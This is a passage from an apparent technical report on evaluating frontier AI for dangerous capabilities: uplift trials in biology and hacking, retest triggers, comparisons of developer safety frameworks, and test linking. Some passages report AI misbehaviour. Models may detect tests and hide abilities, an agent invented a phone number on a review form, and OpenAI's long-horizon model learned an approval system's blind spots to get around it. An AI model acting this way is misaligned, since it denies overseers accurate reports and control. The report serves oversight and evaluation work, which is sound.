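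To check whether the model's recognising the test affected the result, Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend repeating the tasks in a realistic setting with the same scoring, then removing possible clues one at a time to see which of them change the result. People who aren't told which setting is which can check how easily they tell the two apart, but even if they can't, the model may notice something they missed. If a task has no realistic counterpart, Vishwarupe and colleagues class the claim as undetermined.

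A lack of suspicious behaviour is also ambiguous. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. It warned that if future models show far fewer signs of misbehaviour, they may have learned to avoid detection, and that a test before release cannot establish whether they have without deep access to the developer's internal systems. An evaluator without that access should list "the model did not hide its ability" among the assumptions in the claim record and mark it "unsupported".

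## Collecting evidence from users and from deployment

A model tested alone may have an ability that its users cannot draw out, because they ask the wrong questions, ignore a correct answer or give up. To learn whether a capability matters in practice, evaluators can run a randomised uplift study before release and monitor how people use the model afterwards.

### Designing an uplift study

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend testing at least three conditions. One group works with ordinary tools such as web search, a second group also has the model, and the model attempts the same tasks alone. The difference between the two groups' results is the uplift from the model. Comparing the second group with the model alone shows whether the people added anything or merely passed on its answers.

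They express uplift as a ratio:

U = performance with the model / performance without it

The ratio U is 5 whether the success rate rises from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent or from 10 to 50 per cent, so evaluators should also report the difference in percentage points. If nobody succeeds without the model, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign of a new capability that needs the closest scrutiny, although in a small study an infinite ratio may be due to chance.

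Participants should resemble the actor that the claim is about. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, set a maximum level of knowledge for each type of weapon, and a minimum for all but nuclear weapons. For biology, a participant needed at least one relevant college course but could not have finished a degree in the field. The team invited more than 7,000 people to find 527 suitable ones. Even well-matched participants differ from attackers in motive, because they work for pay and risk nothing by failing.

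The comparison group needs the tools that attackers would otherwise use. Most studies give it internet access but no AI. By 2026, however, someone who lacks the newest model can use an older one, so to measure what a release adds, evaluators need another group with the best model already available. They should also keep the group without AI, because each release could add a little and look harmless while their combined effect keeps growing.

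The evaluator also has to decide how many people to recruit. For a one-sided test comparing two success rates, the approximate number in each group is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the expected success rate without the model, and p₂ is the rate the study should be able to detect. The value of z₁ is 1.645 if the evaluator accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The value of z₂ depends on the study's *power*, its chance of detecting a real effect, and is 1.28 for 90 per cent power.

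Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) planned the laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* assuming that 18.8 per cent of people would succeed without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. For those rates, the sample-size formula gives 72 people per group, and they planned for 75. But only 6.6 per cent succeeded without AI. Detecting a doubling of that rate would have taken about 350 people per group, or about 440 at the 95 per cent power that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend.

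### What the main studies found

Five controlled studies published in 2026 provide much of the public evidence. Two are the laboratory trial and the study of attack plans by Gupta and colleagues. A third, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), covers computer-based biology. The other two cover hacking. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run at RAND for the UK's AISI. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of people with experience of penetration testing, which means breaking into systems with the owner's permission.

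| Study | Participants and task | Result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, eight weeks of laboratory work | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without | Ratio 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices, biology problems on a computer | About 17% correct with AI, 5% without | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts, written attack plans | Material uplift for radiological weapons only | Rule required both statistical significance and a minimum size |
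| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 people of different skill levels, three simulated attacks | On the easiest attack, 18 points of uplift for novices and 5 for technical participants | Mostly not statistically significant |
| Yu and colleagues | 40 testers in 20 matched pairs, eight hours on a practice network | 65% reached the internal network with AI, 15% without | Roughly 20 to 70 points of uplift, if the groups are treated as independent |

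In the laboratory trial, novices used harmless materials to attempt the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with goals but no instructions. Only nine people finished the core tasks, four with AI and five without. The study had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its main result is weak evidence about whether AI helps.

The partial results suggest that AI helped somewhat. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and 69 per cent of its members succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent of the other group. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes both a slight hindrance and more than a doubling of success, and they chose this analysis after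 seeing how few people had finished.

Models of the same generation produced a large effect in the computer-based study. They made novices about three and a half times as accurate. Zhang and colleagues report this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The tasks probably explain part of the difference between the two studies, since answering a question about a failed culture is easier than rescuing one by hand. Both groups in the laboratory study also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

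Results also depended on how well users elicited the models' capabilities. Models working alone often outscored the novices using them, for example by 60 to 42 per cent on LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions. A novice's result is therefore not a reliable measure of the most a skilled user could get from a model.

In the study of attack plans, some participants wrote a plan with the model from the start, while others wrote one without it and revised it with the model the next day. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant in both comparisons, after a strict correction for testing many measures, and covered at least 10 per cent of the scoring scale. Fixing the rule in advance was good practice, but the rule makes a reassuring result more likely. For example, a rise in the estimated chance of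 a successful attack from 2 to 11 per cent would not count, because it is only 9 points. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such strict corrections can hide real risks. The study's lead authors worked for Amazon, which added protections against radiological misuse and reported that the model no longer exceeded the limits when retested.

In the RAND trial, half of the participants with AI ran into refusals, so the low uplift reflects the safeguards as well as the models' ability. The trial also could not show much difference between the groups on the two harder attacks, because almost nobody completed them, with or without AI.

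Yu and colleagues found a much larger effect, but they used a newer model, gave people an agent that could act on its own, and recruited people with some prior experience. Nobody can tell from the two studies which of these differences mattered. The highest individual score in Yu and colleagues' study came from someone working without AI.

### Trials that end too late

Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had supported "an extensive wet-lab trial" whose results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. It did not name the trial, but it was probably the one by Hong and colleagues, who thank Anthropic staff for help with its design and operation. That trial began in June 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 during the seventh week and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 to participants in the last week, so participants did most of the work with older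 models. The results came out in February 2026.

The problem is worse in hacking. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks leading models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At least eight months passed between the start of the RAND trial and its publication on 28 May 2026, long enough at that rate for the length to more than triple.

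Four members of the RAND team then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs its own programs. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, according to *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), published four weeks after the trial. The researchers gave it simple prompts that contained no real hacking knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung.

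No novices took part, so this was not a second uplift trial, and the practice systems had no defenders. One model also benefited from progress that an earlier model had left on the target, so at least one result may overstate what an agent would do from a fresh start. Even so, the results are enough reason to stop relying on the trial's reassuring conclusion about the harder attacks. In the trial, people asked a chatbot for advice and did the work themselves, whereas here the agent did the work.

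### Using slow trials to calibrate quick tests

Evaluators cannot run a large human trial for every model, but they can use occasional trials to learn what a quick test score means. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a regression, a formula fitted to past results, that predicts uplift from benchmark scores:

U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

Each B is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is how much uplift changes when that score rises by one point. Evaluators would then run human trials only for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift crosses a threshold.

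Suppose an evaluator has run the small-company hacking trial with three models. The models solved 20, 40 and 70 per cent of a set of practice tasks on their own, and gave people 4, 8 and 14 percentage points of uplift. Each extra point on the practice tasks goes with 0.2 points of uplift. A minor update of one model scores 60, so the forecast is 12 points. Earlier forecasts were wrong by up to 4 points, which gives a range from 8 to 16. The developer's limit of 15 falls within that range, so the claim is unresolved. The developer applies the protections for that verdict while the evaluator arranges a new trial.

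Real data would be much noisier. The trial in the claim record had 100 people per group, and its estimate of 4 points had an upper bound of about 12. Three estimates that uncertain would barely determine a line. Repeated studies of the same model can also give different results. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Vaccaro and colleagues list an uplift ratio of 2.1 from Anthropic's report on the model, for drafting plans to acquire biological weapons, and a ratio of 1.5 from a later Anthropic report.

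The quick test also has to predict results on the task it represents. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest accepting a stand-in task if its results correlate at 0.25 or higher with those of the original task. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation, too little to support a release decision. For laboratory work, a short practical exercise may be a better quick test than written questions, given how differently the two biology studies turned out.

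Nobody appears to have published a working calibration of this kind for a dangerous capability. An evaluator who builds one should stop relying on it when any of these happens:

- A new model scores outside the range of the models in the trials. This will often be true of the most capable new model, so the method suits minor updates better.
- People start using models in a different way, as when agents replace chatbots.
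- The quick test saturates, or its tasks leak into training data.
- The people in the claim become more skilled with AI, or the comparison group's tools improve.
- A spot check finds uplift outside the predicted range.

After the calibration lapses, the quick test can still show that a model solves more tasks than its predecessor, but it cannot measure how much more the model helps people. To shorten this period, the evaluator can keep the laboratory or practice network, ethical approval and a pool of screened volunteers ready.

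### Open-world evaluations

Some abilities show up only in long tasks with real websites, real delays and other people. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving an agent one or a few such tasks and studying closely what it does. The paper looks at five features of these evaluations: whether the task takes place in a live setting, how long and complex it is, how few tasks there are, whether people may help with incidental obstacles, and whether the evaluators judge the run mainly by reading its logs. An evaluation need not have all five.

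In the first trial, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some login details. The run cost about $1,000. Developing the app cost $25, and almost all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved it. According to the logs, the agent also invented a phone number for Apple's review form. A programming score would have missed both the false number and the fact that the agent got the app through review.

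This kind of test gives early warning, because one success shows that something is possible before it becomes cheap or reliable. It also resembles the real activity more closely than a practice task does. But it is hard to repeat under the same conditions, because websites change, later agents can find more information online, and two teams may help their agents in different ways. With one or two runs, luck can easily affect the results more than the difference between two models does. Evaluators can conclude little from a failure, and they can't tell from a success how often the agent would succeed again.

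Kapoor and colleagues recommend stating what the test measures, doing a dry run, watching the agent live, recording every intervention, and publishing logs and costs. Where money allows, evaluators should also repeat the task and report successes for a given budget. They can then build a closed copy of the task for later models. The copy is somewhat less realistic, but evaluators can rerun it under the same conditions.

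Evaluators can only test dangerous capabilities in a live setting if its owner has agreed, as when a company invites an attack on part of its own network. The break-ins during hacking tests in 2026 show why evaluators must monitor these tests live and check that limits on access work. No open-world version of a biological attack is acceptable, so evaluators have to use harmless projects, such as ordering and organising supplies for legitimate laboratory work.

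### Testing the mechanism

According to the claim record for the small-company example, the agent helps people get past points where they would otherwise give up. It might instead help by supplying knowledge they lack or by doing the work itself. If persistence matters most, people with the agent should make more attempts after a failure. If knowledge matters most, they should fail less often on the first attempt. If the agent does the work, the user's skill should make little difference.

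Aguirre and colleagues found that novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. They attribute this to a mixture of basic skills and motivation, so their result does not separate the first two explanations. Yu and colleagues provide evidence against the third, at least for their model. In its one run without a person, their agent found 22 weaknesses but never got into the internal network, while 13 of the 20 people using it did. Those people intervened 1,131 times, and in almost half of those cases they told the agent what to do next.

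One result in the computer-based biology study suggests that AI can help people by finding information for them. In a long virology task, the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper, and the group with AI did no better than the group without. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper already supplied what the model would have contributed. Refusals and a missing part of the instructions also affected that task, so an evaluator would need to repeat it with and without the paper to test this explanation.

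Interviews can fill gaps in the logs if the evaluator checks people's accounts against the record. People's opinions of how useful the model was are a poor measure of uplift. During the laboratory trial, participants with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it grew more confident that it would have helped. People may also not mention problems they had. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6 per cent of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards, but this group may include some who had trouble.

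Surveys can check whether an evaluation's setup matches how people use AI. Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience. Of the 159 who used AI for this work, 54 per cent relied mainly on general coding agents and only 9 per cent on chat interfaces. The respondents were recruited through security communities, so the figures may not describe other testers, let alone criminals. Even so, the results are a reason to doubt that a trial with chatbots represents current practice.

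After release, misuse reports from developers show who tried to use a model for harm and what they asked it to do. If most offenders are experienced criminals automating routine work, evaluators who make claims about novices are considering the wrong users. But these reports cover only people the developer caught, and an increase in reports may mean better detection rather than more misuse. Incident records document harm that occurred, though investigators may not know whether the attacker used AI. Aguirre and colleagues recommend a shared database that links AI misuse with malicious activity online, which would let evaluators compare the two. Neither misuse reports nor incident records can show that a model lacks a capability, and developers cannot monitor copies of a model that people run on their own machines.

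### What internal use revealed at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that when staff began using a model built to work alone for very long periods, it behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's tests before deployment had not captured. In some cases, each step looked acceptable on its own, but the whole sequence led to an outcome that nobody would have approved. OpenAI also warned that such a model can learn an approval system's blind spots and use them to get around it.

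OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. It concluded that test conditions will never perfectly match actual use, so developers should combine testing with limited, monitored deployment and be ready to withdraw the model.

The incidents concerned the model's tendencies more than its abilities, but the same approach can reveal untested abilities. The approach worked because few people had access and OpenAI could switch the model off. Limited deployment is a weak test of misuse because employees seldom behave like attackers. It should follow capability tests instead of replacing them.

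### Turning surprises into changes

Evidence from use improves an evaluation only if someone acts on it. The evaluator should first check that a surprising finding is real and not caused by a fault in the test or the monitoring. The evaluator should then do one or more of the following in response: revisit a named assumption, add a task or change the threat model.

| Surprise | Where it belongs | What the evaluator does |
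|---|---|---|
| Growing cells was easier for novices than Hong and colleagues had expected, even without AI | Assumption about the bottleneck | Marks the assumption "unsupported" and examines which later stages still stop people |
| Acceptable steps added up to an unacceptable outcome at OpenAI | New task | Writes tasks that score the whole sequence |
| An agent completed attacks that people with chatbots could not | Threat model | Adds an unskilled user who hands the whole attack to an agent, with a new mechanism and a new claim |

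Each entry needs a date, the evidence, a responsible person and a deadline. That person can decide to change nothing, since some surprises are rare accidents, but must give a reason. Someone outside the team should be able to read the entries and see which ones nobody has dealt with.

A model may pass new tasks based on incidents only because it has learned to avoid those particular cases. This is a risk when developers use the same observations both to write tests and to strengthen the model, as OpenAI did. The evaluator should therefore write several variants of each incident and keep some of them from the people who train the model.

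## Deciding when to test again

The claim record for the small-company network expires after six months, or sooner if one of its listed events occurs. The six-month limit and the listed events are *retest triggers*, conditions that require the evaluator to test again. A full test can take months, so evaluators cannot repeat it after every small change and must choose triggers carefully.

### What each trigger catches and misses

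| Trigger | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Slow changes that nobody reported, such as users becoming more skilled | Anything sudden between two dates |
| Added training compute | Large training runs, and sooner when training speeds up | Better scaffolds, and training methods that need little computing power |
| Jump on a cheap indicator | Unexpected gains from any change to the model | Abilities the indicator does not cover, gains after it saturates, deliberate underperformance |
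| New scaffold or tool | Gains in a model that has not changed | Scaffolds that attackers keep private |
| Wider access | New kinds of user, and people who retrain a downloaded model | Changes among existing users |
| Weakened safeguards | Easier access to an ability the model already had | Growth in the ability itself |
| Incident | Threats the evaluators had not thought of | Harm that has not happened yet, or that nobody traced to the model |

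Every testing regime needs a maximum interval between tests, because elapsed time is the only trigger that works when nobody has noticed a change. Other triggers should only move the next test earlier.

A developer knows in advance when it will train a model further, add a tool or open access to new users, so it can test before the change reaches anyone. It has no advance notice of a new public scaffold or a real attack. Developers who sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commit to finishing a new assessment before they release a deliberate change to a model. For problems they discover later, they have "a reasonable amount of time" to finish it. The Code also treats incidents and near misses involving similar models as reasons to reassess. This is sensible, since Anthropic found its own models' break-ins only because OpenAI's disclosure led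 it to search its old test runs.

Evaluators can check many versions of a model by using indicators that take little effort to measure. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model, with warning levels chosen beforehand. Its safety advisers can then ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outsiders.

The warning level has to be larger than the noise in the indicator. Suppose a model solves about half of 100 practice tasks, with one attempt at each. If two versions are equally capable and their runs are independent, the newer one will still score at least 5 percentage points higher about a quarter of the time. With 1,000 attempts per version, this happens only about 1 per cent of the time.

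### How long a margin lasts

To set the interval between tests, an evaluator needs to know how fast models are approaching the threshold. Suppose the threshold is the ability to complete hacking tasks that take a human expert 16 hours, and the best current model can manage 4 hours. The margin, meaning the threshold divided by the latest result, is fourfold. If the length of task doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it has grown by:

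growth = 2^(*t* / *d*)

Suppose it doubles every 3.6 months, somewhat faster than the 4.7 months AISI estimated for hacking in February 2026. It then grows about 1.8 times in three months and 3.2 times in six. A fourfold margin is two doublings, so it lasts 7.2 months. The evaluator cannot wait that long, because the test takes time and so does adding safeguards afterwards:

latest start = *d* × log₂(margin) − time needed to test and respond

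If testing and responding take two months, the next test must start within 5.2 months of the last result. An evaluator who started after six months would finish both at eight months, when the best model could already complete tasks almost 19 hours long.

A faster trend shortens the interval by more than one might expect, because the two months stay the same:

| Doubling time | Growth in three months | Growth in six months | A fourfold margin lasts | Latest start |
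|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 months | 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 9.4 months | 7.4 months |
| 3.6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 7.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 2 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 4 months | 2 months |

A sudden jump in capability invalidates the calculation. Suppose that the day after the test, the developer finishes a model that can complete tasks three times as long, up to 12 hours. The remaining margin, a factor of 1.33, would last only a month and a half at the old rate of growth. Even a retest that began at once would finish half a month too late, so the developer would have to add the safeguards first and test afterwards.

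The formula also works only for a quantity that can keep doubling, such as task length, and not for one with a ceiling, such as a percentage score. The trend describes successive leading models, whereas a single released model's capability stays the same until somebody finds a better way to use it. The formula therefore gives the latest acceptable date for the next test, and events may require an earlier one.

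A compute trigger, which requires a new test each time compute grows by a set factor, makes tests more frequent when training speeds up. Developers often measure this growth in *effective compute*, which counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold a year, or 81-fold if progress doubles in speed. A rule that requires a test after every fourfold increase would then require one every 7.6 months at the slower rate and every 3.8 months at the faster one. But OpenAI notes that advances in reasoning can now give models new abilities with less training than before, so evaluators should not rely on a compute trigger alone.

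### Anthropic's move from three months to six

In October 2024, Anthropic adopted a rule requiring comprehensive tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements from later training. The time limit had previously been three months, which Anthropic said had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough tests and better methods.

Anthropic made the change after missing a deadline. In a review of its first year under the policy, it disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days late and had used the extra time to improve elicitation. The company wanted the longer interval to prevent rushed, lower-quality work. This is a serious argument, because a poor test can make a dangerous model look safe. If a good test takes six weeks, testing every three months takes half of the testers' time. Testing every six months takes a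 quarter, which leaves more time for other work, including improving the tests.

But a longer interval between tests calls for a larger margin, and Anthropic dropped its fixed margin in the same revision. The old policy had required a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the tested model and the danger level. Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It judged the risk to be minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. But not knowing the size of the margin is a reason to test more often. A delay of three days is also a better reason to add a short grace period than to double the interval.

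Anthropic could have kept a simpler test every three months and run the comprehensive one every six. That would have given its staff time to improve their methods without leaving a six-month gap. A six-month interval for the comprehensive test is defensible only with frequent checks in between and a stated margin. With a doubling time of 3.6 months and two months to test and respond, that margin would have to cover eight months of growth, or about 4.7-fold.

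### What the current rules require

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and the OpenAI framework rely mainly on events, while Anthropic and the EU Code also set a clock.

| | Clock | Events that call for a new test or report |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A risk report every three to six months | Public release of a significantly more capable model; a finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks |
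| OpenAI | None | A new frontier model or much more capable agent; fine-tuning access, downloadable weights or major new features; an unexpected jump in an updated model |
| Google DeepMind | None in its risk assessment process | First outside release of a new frontier model; a later version with a material increase in capability that could undermine the earlier safety reasoning |
| European Commission | An updated report every six months for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions | Further training, new tools or more computing power per task; changed use; incidents; better test methods, or evidence that the old tests no longer reflect real use |

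Anthropic's schedule sets deadlines for publishing reports but no maximum age for the test results in them. Each report describes the company's models as they stood up to 30 days earlier, so the latest report could be seven months out of date just before the next one appears. The extra analyses of individual models are meant to fill that gap. Anthropic has 30 days to publish its analysis of a model in internal use, but the 30 days start when the company decides that the model could pose significantly greater risks, so a slow decision delays the deadline.

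Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024 matched the interval between tests to the safety margin. The company aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning, and planned warning tests that a model would pass before it came within that same distance of a dangerous level. The 2026 framework still has "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next assessment, but it has no fixed interval, so an outsider cannot work out whether the warning would come early enough. Google DeepMind checks each new model version for a material change in capability after a post-training run, and may test more often if progress speeds up. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the latest framework an improvement but finds that it still depends on internal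 judgement with little external accountability.

OpenAI has a clock in a separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to explain how it meets Californian and EU rules. Every six months, it decides whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. Its wording is looser than the Code's in two places:

- The Code excuses a developer from the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and *affordances* (the tools and access it has) have not changed. OpenAI excuses itself if capabilities have not "materially changed". A new tool might therefore require an update under the Code but not under OpenAI's version of this exception, although OpenAI separately lists riskier integrations as a reason to update.
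- Signatories of the Code commit to running lighter tests at suitable trigger points throughout a model's life. OpenAI says it "may from time to time" run them.

Both documents also excuse the developer if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, another model under the Code's rules. The first exception saves work on a model about to be replaced, but the new model may be late and the old one may stay on sale. A developer using this exception should name the release date and complete the update if that date passes.

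The Code gives signatories two days to tell regulators that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It sets no deadline in days for the retest.

All four sets of rules depend on words such as "material" or "significant", and the developer usually decides whether a change qualifies. An evaluator can reduce that discretion by setting a numerical threshold for each word, such as a rise of 5 points over 1,000 attempts.

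### Approving changes in advance

Medical device regulators have faced a similar problem with AI products that manufacturers keep improving. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* explains that traditional approval assumes a device will not change after it is approved. Under a *predetermined change control plan*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead authorises specified future changes along with the device. The manufacturer can then introduce those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the agreed method. The FDA issued its final guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

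According to *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a plan has three parts: the changes the maker may make, how it will carry out and verify each one against pass marks fixed beforehand, and an assessment of the benefits and risks.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how developers updated Fibresolve, an AI tool for diagnosing a lung disease, under such a plan. The updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for ruling it out. The developers kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and left the test set unchanged. They also had to check that the new version was no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

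These plans are still uncommon. Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA cleared or approved in 2024, 28 had one, and 15 of those were in radiology, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

The idea carries over best to small, frequent changes. Suppose a developer wants to release a compressed copy of a tested hacking agent that is cheaper to run. The plan could allow this without a full human trial if the developer shows that the copy's success rate on practice tasks is less than 5 percentage points above the original's. Suppose the original then succeeds in 40 per cent of its attempts and the copy in 41 per cent. With 400 independent attempts by each, the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on the increase is 6.7 points, so the copy fails the check, but with 1,000 attempts each the bound is 4.6 points and it passes. The developer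 has to pay for enough attempts to rule out an increase of 5 points or more.

The idea is a poor fit for larger changes to a general-purpose model. Fibresolve does one task, and doctors can compare its answers with known diagnoses. There is no complete list of the tasks a general-purpose model can do, and training that improves its programming may also make it better at hacking or planning laboratory work. A developer can specify the training method in advance but not everything the model will learn from it. The maker of a device also controls its updates, whereas outsiders can build a better scaffold for a model without telling anyone.

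The plans also differ in who approves them. The FDA must authorise a device maker's plan before it can be used. AI companies write their own frameworks, and although the EU's AI Office receives their reports, the Code does not require the office to approve a list of future changes. Without outside approval, a developer could put any change on the list. A sound list for a general-purpose model would therefore be short and need the agreement of someone outside the company. It would leave out new types of input, fine-tuning access, downloadable weights and any training meant to add skills.

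### Triggers for the network example

In the small-company example, the human trial takes two months, so the evaluator must start the next one by month four to have a result before the record expires. Nobody should be responsible for watching a signal if a retest would delay their own product launch. Anyone who wants more time must ask the outsider who holds the dated copy of the claim record, and that outsider publishes the reason for any extension. A rule like this could allow a test to be three days late without changing the interval.

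Most of the events below make the record expire at once, and the protections for an "unresolved" claim apply during the retest. But the claim still stands after a successful attack on the safeguards, because it is about the agent with its safeguards off. The last column gives the further step if the developer misses the deadline.

| Signal | Who watches | Retest | If the retest is late |
|---|---|---|---|
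| Four months since the last trial began | Evaluation lead | Full trial, with a result by month six | The record expires and the "unresolved" protections apply |
| Further training, added compute or a new type of input | Training records manager | Agreed check for a listed change, full trial for any other, before release | The new version stays unreleased |
| A rise of 5 points on the monthly practice tasks, over 1,000 attempts | Test engineer | Full trial within two months | Only vetted users keep access |
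| A scaffold that beats the tested one by 5 points on the practice network | Researcher who tries new scaffolds each month | Best-effort test within two weeks, full trial within two months | Only vetted users keep access |
| New user groups, fine-tuning access or downloads | Access compliance officer | Full trial with suitable participants, before the change | Access does not open |
| People combining the agent with another model, or better tools becoming common | Threat analyst | Full trial with the new combination or an updated comparison group, within two months | Only vetted users keep access |
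| An attack that gets past the safeguards | Safeguards lead | Safeguard test within one week | The developer suspends public access |
| A real break-in that contradicts the claim, including one involving a similar model | Security incident lead | Review within two days, full trial within two months | The developer withdraws the agent until the trial ends |

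## Keeping results comparable when the tests change

A retest often needs new tasks, because the old ones have become too easy or have leaked. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* estimates that AI benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, and Kapoor and colleagues note that many replacement benchmarks are already close to saturating too. The evaluator then has an old model's score on one version of the test and a new model's score on another, and needs to know how much of the difference comes from the models.

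### Why raw scores do not carry over

Suppose an evaluator replaces a hacking test with a harder one. A weak model's score falls from 46 to 26 per cent and a strong model's from 93 to 83 per cent, though neither model has changed. Adding 20 points to every new score would correct the weak model's result but give the strong model 103 per cent, so no fixed correction to the percentages will work.

Exam boards have the same problem when they set a new paper each year. Their solution is *linking*, which means putting results from different test versions on one scale. It usually starts from a statistical model that separates how able the test-taker is from how hard the questions are. The simplest is the Rasch model:

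P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Ability and difficulty are measured in the same units. A model has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its ability, a 73 per cent chance if its ability is one unit higher, and an 88 per cent chance if it is two units higher. The invented scores above come from this formula, with every task in the new version one unit harder than its counterpart in the old.

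Rearranging the formula shows why it suits comparisons:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = ability − difficulty

Under the Rasch model, if two AI models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels when the evaluator subtracts one result from the other, leaving only their difference in ability. Any task should therefore give the same comparison, apart from chance. The textbook *AI Measurement Science*, from the Stanford AIMS Lab, gives this as one reason for the Rasch model's special status. Another is that the evaluator needs to know only how many tasks an AI model solved, not which ones, to estimate its ability.

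### Linking two versions through anchor tasks

The Rasch model has no natural zero, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted chances the same. An evaluator who fits the model separately to each version might set zero at the average difficulty of that version's tasks, and an ability of 2.1 would then mean different things on the two scales.

**Anchor tasks** are tasks the evaluator keeps in both versions of the test so that the two versions' scales can be joined. In the example below, each of the five anchors has a difficulty on both scales. The last two columns show what happens if the answers to the two hardest anchors leak into the new models' training data and make those tasks look 1.5 units easier.

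| Anchor | Old scale | New scale | Difference | New scale after leak | Difference after leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | −0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| **Average** | | | **0.8** | | **1.4** |

Without the leak, every anchor looks 0.8 units easier on the new scale, because the tasks around it are harder. The evaluator adds 0.8 to convert a new-scale result to the old scale, so a model's ability of 2.1 becomes 2.9.

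The same method can convert a threshold from an old test to a new one. In the earlier invented case, the company promised strict access controls at 60 per cent, then replaced its tasks and released a model that scored 47. Suppose all the tasks within each version were equally hard, and linking showed that the new ones were 0.9 units harder than the old. A model that would score 60 per cent on the old test would then score 38 per cent on the new one, so the released model, at 47 per cent, was above the threshold.

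### Checking each anchor

The leak raises the average difference to 1.4 and the model's estimated ability to 3.5, which is too high. On a task of difficulty 2.9, the evaluator would expect the model to succeed 65 per cent of the time, when the true rate is 50 per cent.

The evaluator can see the problem by checking each anchor's difference instead of only the average. The difference is 0.8 for anchors 1 to 3 and 2.3 for anchors 4 and 5. If each difficulty estimate has a standard error of 0.2, a difference between two estimates has a standard error of about 0.28, so chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of 1.5. The evaluator sets aside anchors 4 and 5, recalculates the shift as 0.8, and gets 2.9 again.

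This check relies on most of the anchors being sound. If three of the five had leaked, the typical difference would be 2.3, the two good anchors would look faulty, and an evaluator who dropped those two would report an ability of 4.4. If all five had leaked equally, their differences would match and the check would not detect the leak.

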